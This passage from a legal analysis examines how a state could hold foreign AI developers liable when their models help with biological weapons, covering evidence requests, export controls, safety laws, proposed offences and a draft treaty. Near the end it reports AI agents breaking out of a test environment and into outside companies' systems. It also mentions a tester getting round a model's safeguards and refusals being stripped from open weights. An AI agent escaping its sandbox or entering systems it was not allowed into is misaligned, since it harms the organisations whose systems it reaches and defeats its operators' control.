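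P then has to ask F for the data through mutual legal assistance, the formal system by which states gather evidence for one another. Many states will take a voluntary witness statement without checking double criminality, but they require double criminality before they search an office or force a company to hand over documents. In Case B, P needs the research director's emails to prove that he knew of a plot, but F will not seize them unless P can already describe conduct that F punishes. If P alleges only that he accepted a risk, P may get neither the director nor his emails.

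P can get around this in Case A through its case against U. Murder is a crime in both countries, so F can order the company to produce U's conversations as evidence against him. Those records might show that an employee read his plans and left the account open, and P could then make a second request about the company. In Case B, the original developer has no records of U.

Seized evidence can stay behind after the suspect leaves. After Abedini's release, his phones, tablets and memory sticks remained in a safe at the Milan prosecutor's office, according to 9Colonne. American investigators could obtain copies only through a formal request to the Italian ministry, which had not received one at the time.

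EU rules adopted in 2023, which apply from August 2026, let a judge in one member state order some online providers represented in another to hand over data directly. In some cases, authorities in the other state can still object that the conduct is not a crime there, unless the offence is on a list much like the one for arrest warrants. It is unclear whether the rules cover every chatbot service.

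A company may also volunteer U's records, especially if it wants to help catch a poisoner. Its lawyers are likely to stop that once the company becomes a suspect, so P has a practical reason to ask for U's conversations before accusing the developer.

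## Would export controls, new offences or a treaty work better?

So far, P has had to use accomplice liability and weapons offences against a company that may have known nothing about U, and then ask F for both the suspect and the evidence. Legislatures have other tools: export controls, safety duties for developers, new criminal offences and treaties. Ideally, P's tool would cover a company with no tie to P, require a fault that prosecutors can prove, work before anyone is hurt, and be enforceable while the company stays in F, but no existing tool does all four.

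### American export controls

An export control bans sending listed goods, software or technical information abroad without a licence. The exporting state normally imposes it, so in Cases A and B it is mostly a tool for F. P's export controls do not apply to an answer sent from F to P. P may still benefit from F's controls, and many leading developers are American.

The two main sets of US export controls are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, for items with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, for military items. Both cover objects and information, including proprietary know-how for producing certain pathogens and toxins (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). A wilful breach of either can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.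 Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone built a weapon, but they generally have to prove that the accused knew the export was unlawful.

Civil penalties need no such proof. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can be a controlled export, and that the company offering the model is the exporter because it decides who gets access. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category, though nobody checked the answers by building anything. If this reading of the law is correct, an American company in Case A could owe a civil penalty as soon as its model gave U a controlled answer, even if he had tricked the model into giving it. Neither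 agency had endorsed this reading when the article appeared.

Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. Just Security gives three reasons why this exemption may not apply, even if a company argues that its model learned everything from public text. The model can combine scattered facts into something no source contains. Some of the text it learned from may not meet the legal tests for public information, which are stricter under the military rules. And a private answer to one person is not a publication. The developer in Case B has a much better claim to the exemption because it made the same file available to everyone.

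One American rule applies to US persons anywhere in the world, wherever the export starts. It forbids them to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development or production of biological weapons. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under American law. If P is the United States and the employee in Case C is American, the rule covers her work in F. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so the knowledge requirement is easier to meet than the purpose requirement that usually applies in American accomplice law. The rule would still not cover a release that she thought carried a small risk of misuse, and it does not apply to her foreign employer.

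### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule also covered weights trained on hardware under American control. A company in F could therefore have needed an American licence to send its weights to a third country, even if it had no American staff, office or customers. Its only link to the United States would have been the chips it had used, and few other laws would have applied on the basis of such a slight connection.

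The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have covered Case B. CSIS warned that the exemption gave developers a reason to publish. A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could have published them instead, which required no licence.

The licence requirement for weights never took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export rules, abandoned it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) calls this a rescission and reports that the Bureau objected that the rule burdened industry and offended trading partners. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The Trump administration promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's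 Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government was concerned about hacking after a tester found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

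The letter was an extremely effective way to prevent harm. The department did not have to prove fault or wait for someone to be harmed, and Anthropic obeyed the same evening because it is an American company. P could not have expected the same result from such a letter to a company in F.

The order's legal basis was much weaker. The department relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the Bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software without a transfer of the technology itself is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law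 covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The department might answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules do not treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks particular dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, though he doubts that this would justify a ban on all foreign access.

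A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The department relaxed the order for some users three days later and withdrew it on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The withdrawal left the main legal question unsettled.

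Since then, American policy has relied on an officially voluntary framework for government access to new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned it into a licensing system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the government had still not published the framework in October. It was unclear which models it covered, and whether a company that joined could still share its models with other governments. The second uncertainty matters to P because it may want to test F's models before its own people can use them.

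### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls with almost the opposite scope. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies to a list of controlled exports. Until the list is final, companies must register any such export beforehand. The draft uses thresholds such as 10²⁶ training operations and two trillion parameters, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The commerce ministry said the controls would not cover certain services that people use through websites and apps. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

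China's draft therefore focuses on transfers of the technology and largely leaves out hosted services, whereas the American letter restricted one. If the final rules require approval before a company publishes weights, they could prevent a Case B that starts in China. ChinaTalk considers it less clear what counts as exporting a model than as exporting a metal. P would also have no say in the decisions. A home state uses export controls to protect its own security and commercial position, and it may license a release that worries P.

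Export controls cannot stop people from copying weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work at certain chokepoints. But National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that people can host the leading Chinese models anywhere, so the models can't be shut off from the United States.

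### The cost to biosecurity testing

Export controls can also obstruct the tests that would reveal a dangerous model. Suppose an American company asks a British biologist in its San Francisco office to check whether a new model can help with a controlled toxin. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing her the results can count as sending them to the United Kingdom. The civilian rules often require no licence for nationals of allied countries, but the military rules require permission for almost any foreigner and have no useful exception for biological agents.

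Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. A company may therefore use only American testers, who are fewer, or test less. The rule on US persons is also a worry, because a tester who persuades a model to describe weapons work might seem to be assisting that work. Bloomfield and colleagues think such testing should not count as assistance, but want the Bureau to confirm this. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

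The three lawyers acknowledge that the threat of liability also gives companies a reason to find out what their models can do. They propose a narrow exception for genuine testing, done by screened staff who keep records that the government can inspect. Any new offence should include a similar exception, because it would be perverse to punish a company for testing that shows a model should not be released.

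### Safety duties for foreign developers

A state can also make companies meet safety duties before they offer a model to its people. P can do this without controlling the export, because it controls its own market. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, which cover the most serious risks, including help with weapons.

| Law | Foreign companies it covers | Main duties on the largest models | Maximum penalty |
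|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those that place a general-purpose model on the EU market | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No exemption for foreign developers; coverage depends on training compute | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
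| New York's RAISE Act | Those whose models are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws are mostly not criminal. Regulators or attorneys general enforce them with fines, and inadequate testing does not carry a prison sentence. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the rules intentionally or negligently. California's law took effect in January 2026, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its law after the governor signed it, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*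 (2026) explains.

The great advantage of this approach for P is that it does not need U. A regulator can act against a company that never tested its model, without having to prove that anyone knew of a plot or even that one existed. The maximum penalties differ widely between laws. For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is €300 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

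The European law also covers Case B better than most criminal statutes do. Publishing weights can count as placing a model on the market, and the exemptions for open models do not remove the safety duties for the most capable open models. The law is weaker against the man who removed the safeguards, because removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration used more than a third of that computing power.

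Enforcement depends on the company wanting something in P. A foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the Union, and the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with European customers will probably comply. A developer that releases its model weights freely, has no European assets and doesn't mind losing the European market can ignore the fine, and its own courts may refuse to enforce a foreign regulator's penalty.

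### S. 5616 and the crime of defying a ban

A legislature can create a new criminal offence without building on accomplice law. The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have required developers to test powerful models and submit the results to a new Commerce Department office for review before release. The office could have banned the release of a model if it found insufficiently controlled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a banned model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

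The bill handled fault more simply than the existing offences do. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the company knowingly released a model the government had banned, but not that it knew about U. A letter announcing the ban would usually be enough to prove that the company knew of it. The bill also came close to writing uplift into law. It would have measured a model's risk against a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create the threat without such a model.

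It covered models accessible to users in the United States, wherever the developer was. Its definition of "deploy" expressly included an open release, and its definition of "developer" included someone who fine-tunes a covered model. It could have covered both the original developer in Case B and the man who altered its model, but probably not a host that only ran someone else's model.

But the text had a serious gap for foreign developers. The office could start a review only after a developer gave notice, and it could ban a model only after a review. A company in F that released its model without notifying the office could have been fined up to $1 million a day. But it could not have committed the crime that carried a prison sentence, because there would have been no ban to defy. P could fix this by letting its regulator review any model available to its people, with or without a notice,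 or by making a knowing failure to notify a crime.

A later proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government intervene after release as well. It would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order large AI companies to shut down, suspend or slow dangerous models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). The companies would have to keep the technical means to do so. That is practical for a hosted service, but nobody can build a shutdown switch into copies that other people already hold.

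### Chatbots, image generators and hacking agents

Three other proposals attach criminal liability to an AI product in different ways. The GUARD Act, a U.S. Senate bill (*S. 3062*, 2025), aims to protect children from chatbots. Roll Call (2025) described its targets as sexually explicit conversations with minors and encouragement to harm themselves or others. As introduced, it would fine anyone up to $100,000 per offence for designing, developing or making available a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of this conduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), but it still needed to pass both chambers.

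Under this approach, the company's fault concerns what its product might do, not what one user is planning. A weapons version could punish a company that offers a model while recklessly disregarding the risk that it will give serious help with a biological weapon. That would cover the company in Case A even if it had never noticed U. "Poses a risk" would be far too wide a test, because almost any capable model poses some such risk. P would need a threshold, and the baseline in S. 5616 would be a reasonable starting point. P would also need to protect companies that tested their models and acted on the results, because otherwise companies that never tested would be better off.

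The British government took a narrower approach to tools for making images of child abuse. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for that purpose, with up to five years in prison. A similar weapons offence would cover someone who retrained a model to help poisoners, but not the original developer in Case B or a person who removed a model's refusals to write crime novels with it. It would leave out most of the hard cases, but it would also avoid most of the objections from open science. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved bodies legally test whether models can make such images. Biosecurity testers want the same kind of exception.

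The hacking proposal followed incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company can be liable under the main American hacking statute when an agent acts without direct human instruction. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

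Their bill addresses a different problem from Case A, where a person decides to commit the crime and the model only helps. The bill would be a closer guide if an AI agent ordered materials or directed laboratory equipment by itself. P would then have to decide what fault to require of each company. The operator that started the agent may have seen its instructions, while the developer may know only the results of its own tests.

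### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

A new national offence does not help P extradite anyone from F if F has no matching crime, but a treaty could require F to adopt the same offence. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, began work on such a treaty in 1996. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains that the draft would make it an international crime for any person to develop, acquire, transfer or use these weapons, or to "assist, encourage, induce, order, or direct" someone else to do so. The Netherlands presented the draft to a working group of the Council of the European Union in January 2002, but states have never adopted it.

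The draft would fill several gaps in the existing weapons treaties. Parties would have to claim jurisdiction over offences committed on their territory, by their nationals, or against their nationals or vital interests. For the use of a weapon, they would also have to claim jurisdiction over anyone found on their territory. A suspect who travelled to another party's territory would face much the same extradite-or-prosecute rule as under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention.

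The draft's language on assistance is broad enough to cover AI. One of the commentary's examples is a seller of "material or expertise" who knowingly gives substantial assistance to another state's weapons programme. The threatened state could seek the seller's extradition from any party. A company that kept serving U after the police had named him would be in much the same position, since technical answers are a form of expertise and the offence of assisting does not require a shipment.

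Because the draft requires a person to act "knowingly", a company that released a general-purpose model and never learned of U would probably commit no offence, and neither would the developer in Case B. The draft concerns individuals, so P would have to use its national law to convict a company. It also does not cover nuclear weapons. It would apply before an attack, because it makes developing a weapon and preparing to use one crimes in themselves.

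The draft was written with scientists, suppliers and officials in mind, and a modern version would need more on evidence. P would want F to preserve a user's conversations quickly and identify the model that answered him. It would also want the treaty to require F to treat knowingly refusing to cut off a named poisoner as assistance. But a treaty binds only the states that join. A government that hopes to attract developers with light rules has good reason to stay out, and even a widely ratified treaty would do little about a company based in that country.

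### The Council of Europe's questionnaire

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, has been considering whether to create a criminal law treaty on AI. Its secretariat's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) collects answers from 24 countries. The Council asked them whether they wanted an instrument, similar to its Convention on Cybercrime, that would define crimes people commit with the help of AI.

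Two of the offences it asked about could matter for weapons. One concerns "dark AI", meaning systems specially designed for malicious purposes, including helping with any crime. Like the British offence on image generators, it would suit a model altered to help poisoners but not a general-purpose one. The other would punish supplying an AI system that national or European law already bans. This could make defying a regulator's decision a crime in several countries, much as S. 5616 would have done in one. If F and P both adopted the offence, P would have a better chance of getting F to extradite an executive who had defied a ban, provided that F's law also banned the model.

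Belgium's answers suggest that agreement may take a long time. Belgium saw no need for either offence for now and did not think a convention was necessarily required. Yet it expected most intentional offences involving AI to go unpunished, unless someone had expressly used or programmed the system to commit them. If states did write a convention, Belgium wanted it to cover jurisdiction, extradition, digital evidence and cooperation by AI platforms. P most needs F's help with these matters, and states might agree on them sooner than on a new crime.

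### Combining an order with an offence

| Tool | Company with no other tie to P | Fault | Before harm? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F's export controls | Yes, but F decides | Wilfulness for crimes; none for many civil penalties | Yes | Strong in F |
| P's safety duties | Yes, if it offers the model in P | Often negligence or less | Yes | Strong if it has business in P |
| Crime of defying P's ban | Yes, if P's law covers models available there | Knowledge of the ban | Yes, if P acts in time | Fines in P; extradition needs a similar law in F |
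| Crime of reckless release | Depends on how P drafts it | Recklessness | Possible | Same difficulty with extradition |
| Treaty like the Harvard Sussex draft | Individuals, where a party has jurisdiction | Knowledge | Yes, for weapons work already under way | Strong only among parties |

P can get further by combining safety duties with a crime of defying a regulator's order. Suppose P's regulator tests the hosted model from Case A, finds that it gives novices serious help with a pathogen, and orders the company to fix it or stop serving P within fourteen days. If the company keeps selling subscriptions in P after that, P can prosecute it for something it knowingly did in P's market, without tracing any answer to an attack. The maximum penalty should be lower than for helping a murderer, because the crime is defying the regulator.

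F would probably refuse to extradite anyone if it had no similar crime, so P would have to rely on fines, seized revenue and blocking the service. These measures put strong pressure on a company that wants P's customers, but a determined user can still reach the service through a VPN.

In Case B the order has to arrive before the developer publishes. P would need notice of the release, access to the model and enough time to test it, and would depend on a foreign company or on F for all three. A small agreement between the two governments to share test results before publication might therefore protect P better than a long prison sentence that its courts could impose only afterwards.
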